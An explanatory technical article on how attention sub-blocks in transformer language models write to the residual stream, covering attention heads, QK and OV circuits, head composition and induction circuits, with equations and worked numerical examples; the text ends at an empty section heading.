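# How attention sub-blocks update the residual stream in transformer language models

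## The residual stream and the two kinds of layer that add to it

A transformer language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts how a text continues, one short piece at a time. Each piece of the text has its own vector, a long list of numbers, which the model's layers change only by adding other vectors to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. An attention sub-block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sub-block computes its addition at each position using only the vector already there. Each contribution is a vector with as many entries as the stream itself, so researchers can record, measure, remove or replace it.

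### From text to prediction

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix is a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The length of each row sets the width of the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts this width at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about money as in one about rivers, so the layers have to add the information that distinguishes the two meanings.

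Transformers also need a way to represent word order. Older models add a position vector to the embedding. Most recent models instead encode position within the attention computation, which keeps it out of the initial stream (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each with one attention sub-block followed by one MLP sub-block. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. If the text ends in "Barack", "Obama" should get a high score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

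### One layer in two equations

Write $h_l$ for the residual stream of one token at the input of layer $l$. The layer updates it in two steps:

$$h'_l = h_l + a_l, \qquad a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h'_l + m_l, \qquad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_l))$$

The vector $a_l$ is the layer's attention write, and $m_l$ is its MLP write. The first equation omits the normalized streams of all earlier tokens, which the attention sub-block also uses to compute $a_l$. The attention write is a sum over several attention heads that work in parallel. The MLP sub-block receives a stream that already contains $a_l$, so some of attention's effect on the prediction may reach the output only through $m_l$.

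Norm stands for a rescaling that keeps a vector's entries in a workable range. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Llama 2 and many later models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

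The position of the rescaling matters more here than which version a model uses. In the equations above, each sub-block receives a rescaled copy of the stream and adds its output to the unscaled original. This is pre-normalization, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes as the current standard. The original transformer instead normalized the sum after each sub-block $f$, computing $\mathrm{Norm}(h + f(h))$. Each normalization therefore also rescaled everything added earlier, and training was less stable.

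With pre-normalization nothing rescales the stream between the first layer and the last. Substituting each layer's equations into the next gives, for a model with $L$ layers,

$$h_{L+1} = h_1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l).$$

The final vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of every attention and MLP sub-block. A 96-layer model adds 193 vectors this way, 96 of them from attention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, treats this sum as central to the field because it splits a model's computation into separate contributions.

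### Giving credit to single components

Suppose the model applied its unembedding matrix directly to $h_{L+1}$. The logit of a word would be the dot product of $h_{L+1}$ with that word's vector $u$ in the unembedding matrix. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the logit would split exactly into $u \cdot h_1$ plus the terms $u \cdot a_l$ and $u \cdot m_l$ for each layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends this split to individual attention heads. A researcher can then rank components by how much each raises or lowers the logit of "Obama".

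Real models normalize once more before the unembedding, and this complicates the split. With RMSNorm, and with the learned weights folded into $u$, the logit is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(u \cdot h_1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (u \cdot a_l + u \cdot m_l)\right),$$

where $s$ is the root mean square of the final vector. If $s$ stays at the value it had when the model processed the text, the split is still exact and every term is simply divided by the same number. But $s$ depends on all the writes together. Take away one write and $s$ changes, and with it the share of every other component.

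A toy example with two-number vectors shows how much this can matter. The embedding is (1, 1) and a single attention write adds (6, 0), so the final vector is (7, 1). Its root mean square is 5, so normalization turns it into (1.4, 0.2). For a word whose vector $u$ is (1, 0), the logit is 1.4, with 1.2 attributed to the attention write and 0.2 to the embedding under the split. Without the write, the vector is (1, 1), its root mean square is 1, and the logit is 1.0. Deleting the write therefore lowers the logit by only 0.4, even though its share in the split is 1.2.

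The normalization before each sub-block raises the same difficulty inside the model. Elhage and colleagues address it by merging everything in LayerNorm except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division then scales all the contributions passing through a sub-block by one number for each token. They accept that contributions passing through different sets of layers are no longer easy to compare. Many later analyses, including the equations of Zhang and colleagues, leave normalization out of the notation.

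A further problem remains even when the scale is held fixed, as John Hewitt explains in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream at a middle layer does not simply shift the final stream by $v$. Every later sub-block receives a different input, and because the MLP sub-blocks and the normalizations are nonlinear, what the sub-blocks write changes in ways that no simple rule predicts. Hewitt adds that even a network without a residual stream is trivially "linear" in its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the rest. The sum correctly describes a computation that has already happened, but it is much less reliable for predicting what the model would do if one term were different, so methods that use it for such predictions have to be tested by experiment.

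### The stream as a communication channel

Elhage and colleagues, who studied small transformers with attention sub-blocks and no MLPs, describe the stream as a communication channel, and most later work adopts this description. The stream does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another only through it. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it. A sub-block in layer 3 can therefore affect one in layer 20 directly, and multiplying the output matrix of the first by the input matrix of the second gives a measure of how strongly the two connect. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights.

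The residual stream has many more dimensions than the 64 or 128 that a single attention head often works with, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of the stream without interfering. But the stream is also crowded, because an MLP sub-block typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the MLP units in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and a similar number of units in the later layers read from the same stream.

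Elhage and colleagues also argued that the stream has no preferred coordinates, or "privileged basis". Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. On this view, the 17th number in the vector has no more meaning than any other direction, so researchers should study directions rather than individual entries.

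The architecture gives the stream's individual coordinates almost no special role, but some coordinates do stand out in trained models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values in a typical layer. Random directions would almost never line up with single coordinates in this way. The effect remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, and rotating the trained model barely changed its performance. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

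In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked whether single coordinates correspond across models. They took 12 language models, nine of them transformers, and matched each coordinate of one model to its most correlated coordinate in another, using responses to 627 sentences. In comparisons between Pythia-160M and the other models, the average correlation on held-out sentences was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but correlations were higher with the original coordinates in all 12 pairs. The original coordinates also fell well short of the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find. Treating the stream as a space of directions therefore remains a reasonable default, though a few very large coordinates can dominate a measurement that combines all of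 them.

### Models that depart from the standard layer

EleutherAI's open model GPT-J computes attention and MLP in parallel from the same $h_l$, so the input to its MLP sub-block does not include the attention write of the same layer. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalize each sub-block's output before adding it to the stream, so their attention write is the normalized vector. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses this practice in detail. The unrolled sum holds both for GPT-J and for models that normalize sub-block outputs.

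Some designs from 2026 change the sum. DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) replaces the single stream with several parallel ones. Each sub-block receives a weighted mixture of the streams and returns its output to them in learned proportions, while a separate matrix mixes the streams with one another at every step. That matrix has no negative entries, and its rows and columns each sum to 1, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal. *Attention Residuals* (2026) replaces the fixed weight of 1 on every earlier output with learned weights, so each sub-block receives a weighted mixture of those outputs. As *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, this allows the model to favour some earlier sub-blocks over others.

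The stream in such models is still a weighted sum of contributions, but the weights now vary with the layer and often with the text. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most existing interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. Findings from GPT-2 or Llama may not hold for these newer designs.

### Comparing writes and testing their effects

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their length. It is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

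$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}.$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, although one is twice as long as the other. The cosine is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Whether a cosine is high depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so a cosine of 0.3 between two attention writes would be much larger than expected by chance.

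Researchers intervene on a model to test whether it uses what a cosine measures, since the cosine alone can't show this. In an ablation, they remove a component's output, or replace it with something uninformative, and observe what changes. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If setting $a_{10}$ to zero and running the remaining layers lowers that probability to 0.3, the attention write of layer 10 evidently mattered for this prediction. However, zero can be an unnatural value for a write, and some of the drop may occur because later layers receive an input unlike anything in training. Many experimenters therefore use the component's average output over many texts instead.

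Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. For example, the experimenter runs the prompt "The capital of France is" and saves the attention write of one layer at the last token, then runs "The capital of Italy is" with the saved vector in place of that layer's own write. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the saved write carried enough information about the country to decide the answer. If the answer stays the same, the information may still be in the write, since other components can carry it too. In both interventions, later layers compute on the changed residual stream, so the results include indirect effects that the split of the logits misses.

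These tools are relevant to three questions about attention. How long are the vectors that attention sub-blocks add to the stream, and in which directions do they point? Do the vectors from successive layers resemble each other, or does each layer add something different? What can the model no longer do when these vectors are removed?

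## How an attention sub-block computes what it adds

The attention heads in a layer receive the same normalized stream. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, combines some information from their streams in proportion to the weights, and converts the result into a vector with the same dimension as the stream. The attention write $a_l$ is the sum of these vectors over all the heads.

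### One head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the normalized stream vector at position $i$, with $d$ entries. Each head has four weight matrices, which are learned during training and then stay fixed. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each map a stream vector from $d$ numbers to $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers. The output matrix $W_O$ maps a vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers back to $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that interpretability researchers often study, $d$ is 768 and $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64.

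At position $i$, the head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every token up to and including the current one:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j \qquad (j \le i).$$

The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match. The head divides it by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

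$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Tokens after position $i$ get no weight, because during training the model has to predict them. The weights for all pairs of positions make up the head's attention pattern. Finally, the head takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by the output matrix:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O r_i.$$

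The vector $o_i$ is the head's contribution to the stream at position $i$.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, explains the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ in a footnote. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$. With 64 entries, scores would typically be about 8 away from zero without the division. Softmax turns a gap of 8 between two scores into a ratio of weights of about 3,000 to 1, so an untrained head would put almost all its weight on a single token. The division brings the typical gap closer to 1, and a gap of 1 gives a ratio of about 2.7 to 1.

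Token $j$ adds $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the stream at position $i$. The length of this vector depends on the value vector $v_j$ as well as the attention weight $A_{ij}$, so a token with a large weight can still make a small contribution. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes put their weight on a default token when nothing in the text matches the query. That token's value vector is small, so the head adds little. They therefore plotted attention patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

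### Concatenating heads or adding them

In most descriptions of the transformer, including the original in *Attention Is All You Need*, the layer places the heads' result vectors end to end and multiplies the combined vector by a single large output matrix, which looks different from summing the heads' results. In the original, a layer has eight heads of width 64, so the combined vector has 512 numbers.

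The two descriptions are equivalent. In a matrix multiplication, each number in the concatenated vector multiplies one column of the large matrix. The first 64 columns therefore handle only the first head's result, the next 64 only the second head's, and so on. Cutting the matrix into blocks along these lines gives, for $H$ heads,

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{(1)} & \cdots & W_O^{(H)} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ r^{(H)} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{n=1}^{H} W_O^{(n)} r^{(n)}.$$

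*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) gives the same argument in an appendix. Software uses the concatenated form because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones. The sum is more useful for analysis because it gives each head its own vector in the stream. No head takes the output of another head in the same layer as input, so removing one leaves the outputs of the others unchanged, and any further effects appear only in later sub-blocks. Some models also add a constant bias vector to the sum, which doesn't belong to any one head.

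In many recent models, heads share some of their matrices. The baseline model in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 32 sets of queries but only four sets of keys and values, so eight heads share each set of keys and values. Every head still has its own attention pattern and its own block of the output matrix, and the sub-block adds the sum of 32 vectors to the residual stream.

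### The QK and OV circuits

Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, and substitution removes them from the equations:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

Elhage and colleagues call the two products the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit takes two stream vectors and returns a score, so it determines where the head attends. The OV circuit takes an attended token's stream vector and returns the vector that the head would add if it put all its attention weight on that token.

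The head's four weight matrices affect what it does only through the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. For example, doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ would change the queries and keys but leave every score the same. It therefore makes sense to analyse the two products instead of the four separate matrices. No one would run a model using the products, though, because they are much larger. In GPT-2 small, each product has 589,824 entries, six times as many as its two factors together.

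Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. This adds a matrix to the QK circuit, which becomes $W_Q^\top R_{\tau} W_K$, where the rotation $R_\tau$ depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. The same pair of stream vectors can then get a high score when the tokens are adjacent and a low one when they are 50 positions apart. The OV circuit contains no such rotation.

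Because a head computes where to attend separately from what to copy, it makes some characteristic errors. Elhage and colleagues studied these in models with a single attention layer and no MLP sub-blocks, where a head's effect involves the attended token, the current token and the predicted token. Suppose a head attends to "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", and raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the OV circuit has no access to the current token, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the trained weights.

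In these one-layer models, multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table of how much each attended token changes the logit of each predicted token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues summarized it by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits when the head attends to it, which is a form of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. The measure is imperfect because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits.

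### Why the write is linear when the pattern is held fixed

A head's output depends on the streams through both the attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the term $W_{OV} x_j$. The first dependence is nonlinear because of the softmax, while the second is a matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest a thought experiment in which one runs the model on a text, saves every attention pattern, and runs it again using the saved patterns instead of recomputing them. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of the normalized streams.

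Normalization is the remaining obstacle. With RMSNorm, and with its learned weights merged into $W_V$, each $x_j$ is the raw stream $h_j$ divided by its root mean square $s_j$. If one holds that number fixed too, the head's output is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{A_{ij}}{s_j}\, W_{OV}\, h_j,$$

which is linear in the residual stream itself. LayerNorm behaves in the same way except for a constant term, as Ferrando and colleagues explain.

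Since each $h_j$ is the sum of an embedding and all earlier writes, a head's output splits into one part for every combination of attended token and earlier write. A researcher can use this to calculate, for example, how much of a head's output at the end of a sentence came from the layer 3 MLP's write at the subject. Like the split of the logits, this split holds only for a completed run, because a different stream would also change the patterns and divisors.

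Some newer designs add a third nonlinearity. Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team multiplied each entry of the result vector $r_i$ by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's normalized stream. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this gate lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76. They attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity, because without a gate $W_V$ and $W_O$ combine into a single linear map of low rank. In a gated model the OV circuit becomes $W_O\, G_i W_V$, where $G_i$ is a diagonal matrix of gate values that differs from token to token, so the write is linear only if the gates are also held fixed.

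### How much of the stream one head can reach

The result vector $r_i$ has only $d_{\text{head}}$ entries, so multiplying it by $W_O$ produces a combination of that many columns. Each head in GPT-2 small has width 64 and therefore always writes into the same 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, whatever the text. Reading is limited in the same way, because $W_V$ maps a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero, and nothing in that subspace can affect what the head copies. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, reports that trained heads often effectively use far fewer dimensions than their width allows. The 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer have 768 dimensions in total, enough to cover the whole stream if their subspaces did not overlap, but the architecture does not prevent overlap.

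Each head can carry only limited information, so a layer can move more from one token by attending to it with several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found signs of this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They broke the weight matrices into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. One piece of the query matrices and one of the key matrices, both spanning several heads in the same layer, together produced high attention scores for recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them.

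The OV circuits of these heads read from subspaces that overlapped about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less. If that is right, several heads that attend to the previous token can each carry information from a different part of that token's residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak because most of the overlaps were close to the random baseline.

### An example in four dimensions

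In this example, the stream has four numbers per token, the layer has two heads of width 1, and we leave out normalization. The text has two tokens. The earlier token's stream is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the current token's is (0, 1, 0, 0).

Head A's query is coordinate 2 of the current token, and its key for each token is 2.2 times that token's coordinate 1. The query is 1, and the keys are 2.2 for the earlier token and 0 for the current one. Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 2.2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. The head's value is coordinate 1, which is 1 for the earlier token and 0 for the current one, so the weighted sum is about 0.9. The output matrix writes twice this number to coordinate 3, so the head's output is about (0, 0, 1.8, 0).

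Head B puts all its attention weight on the current token. It reads coordinate 2, which is 1, and writes −0.5 times that value back to the same coordinate, so its output is (0, −0.5, 0, 0).

The attention write is the sum of the two, (0, −0.5, 1.8, 0). The concatenated form gives the same answer, with one column of the large output matrix for each head:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ -0.5 \\ 1.8 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

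Adding the write to the current token's stream gives (0, 0.5, 1.8, 0).

Head A copied information from the earlier token into a previously empty coordinate. Coordinate 1 of the current token is still 0, so later layers can distinguish a token that has this property from one that only follows such a token. Head B halved coordinate 2 by adding a vector that points in the opposite direction. Some heads in trained models do this too.

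The example also shows what it means to hold the attention pattern fixed. Suppose the earlier token's stream were (2, 0, 0, 0). With the weights still at 0.9 and 0.1, head A would write 3.6 to coordinate 3, twice as much as before. If the head recomputed its weights, the larger key would raise the weight on the earlier token to 0.99, and the head would write about 3.95. With normalization, doubling the whole vector would not change the write, because the rescaling would undo the doubling.

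### How a later head uses an earlier write

Later heads compute their queries, keys and values from a stream that includes the write. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by three routes, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Since a head has three input matrices, each route has its own matrix of virtual weights:

$$W_Q^{\text{late}} W_O^{\text{early}}, \qquad W_K^{\text{late}} W_O^{\text{early}}, \qquad W_V^{\text{late}} W_O^{\text{early}}.$$

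In GPT-2 small, each product is a 64 × 64 matrix. If a product is zero, the earlier head's write has no direct effect on that input of the later head, however large the write is. In the four-dimensional example, the virtual weight from head A is 1 × 2 = 2 for a later head that uses coordinate 3 as its key, and 0 for one that uses coordinate 4.

Wang shows exactly how an earlier write enters an attention score. Leaving normalization aside, split the stream at each position into $w_i$, which is what the earlier head wrote there, and $\bar{x}_i$, which is everything else. The later head's score is then a sum of four terms:

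$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \underbrace{\bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j}_{\text{without the write}} + \underbrace{\bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j}_{\text{through the key}} + \underbrace{w_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j}_{\text{through the query}} + \underbrace{w_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j}_{\text{through both}}.$$

Through the key, the earlier head changes how strongly position $j$ attracts attention. Through the query, it changes what the current position matches.

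V-composition changes what the later head copies, but not its attention pattern. If the earlier head moved information from token 3 to token 5, and the later head attends from token 9 to token 5, the later head can copy some of that information to token 9. The pair then acts like a single head whose OV circuit is the product of the two OV circuits and whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

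To find out how much virtual heads matter, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model without MLP sub-blocks several times on the same text. They saved the attention patterns from a normal run and forced the model to use them in every later run. In the second run, they saved each head's output without adding it to the stream, so each output depended only on the embeddings. In the third run, they added these saved outputs to the stream, so heads could affect the prediction individually but not in chains. Allowing chains of two heads then improved the predictions only slightly. The researchers expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

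Researchers can also estimate composition from the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues used a composition score, which for K-composition is

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{late}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{early}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{late}} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{early}} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. If the two heads' subspaces have a random orientation to each other, the average of $C^2$ is $1/d$. Wang computed the score for every pair of heads in seven models. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs scored clearly above chance for K-composition and 34% clearly below. For V-composition only 25% were above and 65% below, and in the other six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, at least half the pairs were also below chance. Wang does not know why later heads so often avoid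 copying what earlier heads wrote.

Scores like these show which connections the weights allow, but a model may make little use of some of them on real text. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, note that the composition score gives extra weight to directions in which the matrices have large singular values, so a few strong directions can dominate it. Their alternative measures only how much two subspaces overlap. Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures largely agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, however, the correlations range from −0.25 to 0.19, so a list of a model's strongest connections depends heavily on the measure used.

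### The wiring of the induction circuit

The best-understood example of composition is a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Lena Novak" and later "Lena" again, where each name is one token. A model with two attention layers can predict "Novak" even if the name never occurred in its training data.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Novak" it copies information about "Lena" into the stream, in directions that the embedding of "Novak" does not use. The stream at "Novak" now represents both the token and the fact that "Lena" came before it.

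In the second layer, an induction head computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, and its queries from each token's own embedding. At the second "Lena", the query matches the key at "Novak", because that key encodes "Lena". The head attends to "Novak", and its OV circuit copies that token, which raises the logit of "Novak". Without an earlier "Lena", the head attends mostly to the first token and adds little.

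The four-dimensional example contains half of this circuit. Let the earlier token be "Lena" and the current one "Novak", so that head A is the previous-token head. When "Lena" appears again, coordinate 1 of its stream is 1 again. A second-layer head that uses coordinate 1 as its query and coordinate 3 as its key gives "Novak" a score of 1 × 1.8 = 1.8, and gives 0 to any token whose coordinate 3 is empty. If the head uses coordinate 2 as its value, it reads the 0.5 that head B wrote there.

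The circuit depends on K-composition. A single layer cannot implement it, because before any attention takes place, nothing in the stream at "Novak" connects that token to "Lena". The induction head's attention pattern would break down without the previous-token head, but the pattern alone does not show this dependence. Elhage and colleagues note that models that add position vectors to the embedding can also use Q-composition. An earlier head finds the first "Lena" and copies its position vector, and a later head uses that vector in its query to attend one position further on.

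Elhage and colleagues checked their account in a two-layer model without MLP sub-blocks. The account requires the key term of the score to favour identical tokens and the OV circuit to copy, so both should have mainly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads in the model met both conditions. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together does not help.

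Elhage and colleagues originally reported, incorrectly, that the only significant composition in the model was K-composition with a single previous-token head. They later found a bug in the code behind their composition diagram. After the correction, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The simple circuit is therefore a minimal version, and even a two-layer model has a more complex one.

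Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examined an even simpler case in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their model had two attention layers with one head each, no MLP sub-blocks, and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It received a list of labeled items, followed by one of the items, and had to give that item's label. Only four subspaces of the residual stream can be active in such a model. One holds the original token and position embeddings, and another holds what the first head copies from them. The other two hold what the second head copies, one from the embeddings and one from the first head's output.

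When Muşat and colleagues expressed the trained weights in terms of these subspaces, one simple block dominated each step. The first head attends to the previous position. The second compares the current token with the tokens that the first head copied, and attends where they match. The output layer then directly reads the token that the second head copied. This is the circuit that Elhage and colleagues described, in which K-composition does the matching. The subspace for V-composition exists, but the prediction barely depends on it.

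A variant of the model makes the comparison more exact. Muşat and colleagues placed each layer's output next to the existing stream instead of adding it, so the contributions could not mix. They proved that, under idealized training conditions, 19 numbers describe all the weights. Four of them correspond to the four terms of the attention score, applied to the content of tokens. By the end of training, only three had grown large: one for attending to the previous item, one for the key term, and one for copying the label to the output. Training with the other 16 fixed at zero produced almost the same learning curve.

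The small number of subspaces follows from the architecture. Each additional one-head layer doubles the number, because the new head can copy from every existing subspace, and 12 such layers would give 4,096. Examining the trained model showed that it uses very few of the available connections. Larger models have many heads per layer and MLP sub-blocks that transform what the heads write, and their streams do not separate as neatly.

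Still, the same wiring appears in less restricted models. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a two-layer model with nine heads per layer on a matching task. When the error dropped during training, previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second. In GPT-2 small, Wang ranked connections from the weights alone and found that one previous-token head, head 11 of layer 4, had the strongest K-composition with each of the five induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues, using a different measure, also found strong links from this head to induction heads. Interventions on somewhat larger models also support this pattern. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight or nine previous-token heads from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction test to zero, although the intact models had solved only 4% and 1% of the cases.

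## How large attention writes are and how they point relative to the stream

An attention write can turn a short residual stream sharply and leave a long one almost unchanged. Its effect depends on the relative write size $r$, which compares the two lengths, and on the cosine $c$ between the write and the stream:

$$r = \frac{\lVert a_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}, \qquad c = \cos(a_l, h_l).$$

A write with $r = 0.2$ is a fifth as long as the stream it is added to. For an MLP write, that stream is $h_l + a_l$.

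### How far a write can turn the stream

Adding the write gives a stream with squared length $\lVert h_l \rVert^2 (1 + 2rc + r^2)$. The dot product of the new stream with the old one is $\lVert h_l \rVert^2 (1 + rc)$, so

$$\cos(h_l,\, h_l + a_l) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}.$$

For a perpendicular write, $c = 0$ and the formula reduces to $1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$. The cosine between the old stream and the new one is then 0.98 at $r = 0.2$, 0.89 at $r = 0.5$, and 0.71 (a turn of 45 degrees) at $r = 1$.

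The direction of a short write has little effect on the cosine between the stream before and after it. When $r$ is below 1, the write that turns the stream most points partly backwards, with $c = -r$, and gives a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. For $r = 0.2$ this is again about 0.98, the lowest cosine a write of that size can produce.

Suppose the stream is (10, 0, 0) and one layer adds (0, 2, 0), which gives (10, 2, 0). The next layer might add the same vector again, the opposite vector (0, −2, 0), or an unrelated one such as (0, 0, 2). The cosine between the two writes is 1, −1 or 0, but the cosine between the streams before and after the second write is 0.98 in all three cases. A cosine near 1 between the streams of adjacent layers therefore shows only that the write was small relative to the stream or pointed along it. Researchers have to compare the writes themselves to find out whether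 successive writes resemble each other.

*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the cosine between the residual streams at consecutive layers in Meta's OPT models. The median exceeded 0.95 in all seven sizes tested, and in the 175-billion-parameter model it was about 0.99 from the second layer on. If the updates were perpendicular to the stream, a cosine of 0.99 would mean that attention and MLP together added a vector about 0.14 times as long as the stream. The paper also compared the lengths directly and found that the stream was much longer than what either sub-block added. Because consecutive layers receive almost the same input, a small network can predict a layer ahead which heads and MLP units will matter. Computing only those made OPT-175B generate text more than twice as fast.

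Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that adjacent streams in Llama 3.1 70B also have cosines close to 1. They attribute this to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's vectors to point in a narrow range of directions. The angle formula offers a simpler explanation, because short writes would produce the same cosines even in a model whose vectors were spread evenly over all directions.

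Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, examined the two sub-blocks separately in Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Attention writes were shorter than MLP writes and changed the stream's direction less. Both became somewhat longer in the later layers, yet the cosines between successive states of the stream rose with depth, as expected if the stream grows faster than the writes.

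### Why the stream grows with depth

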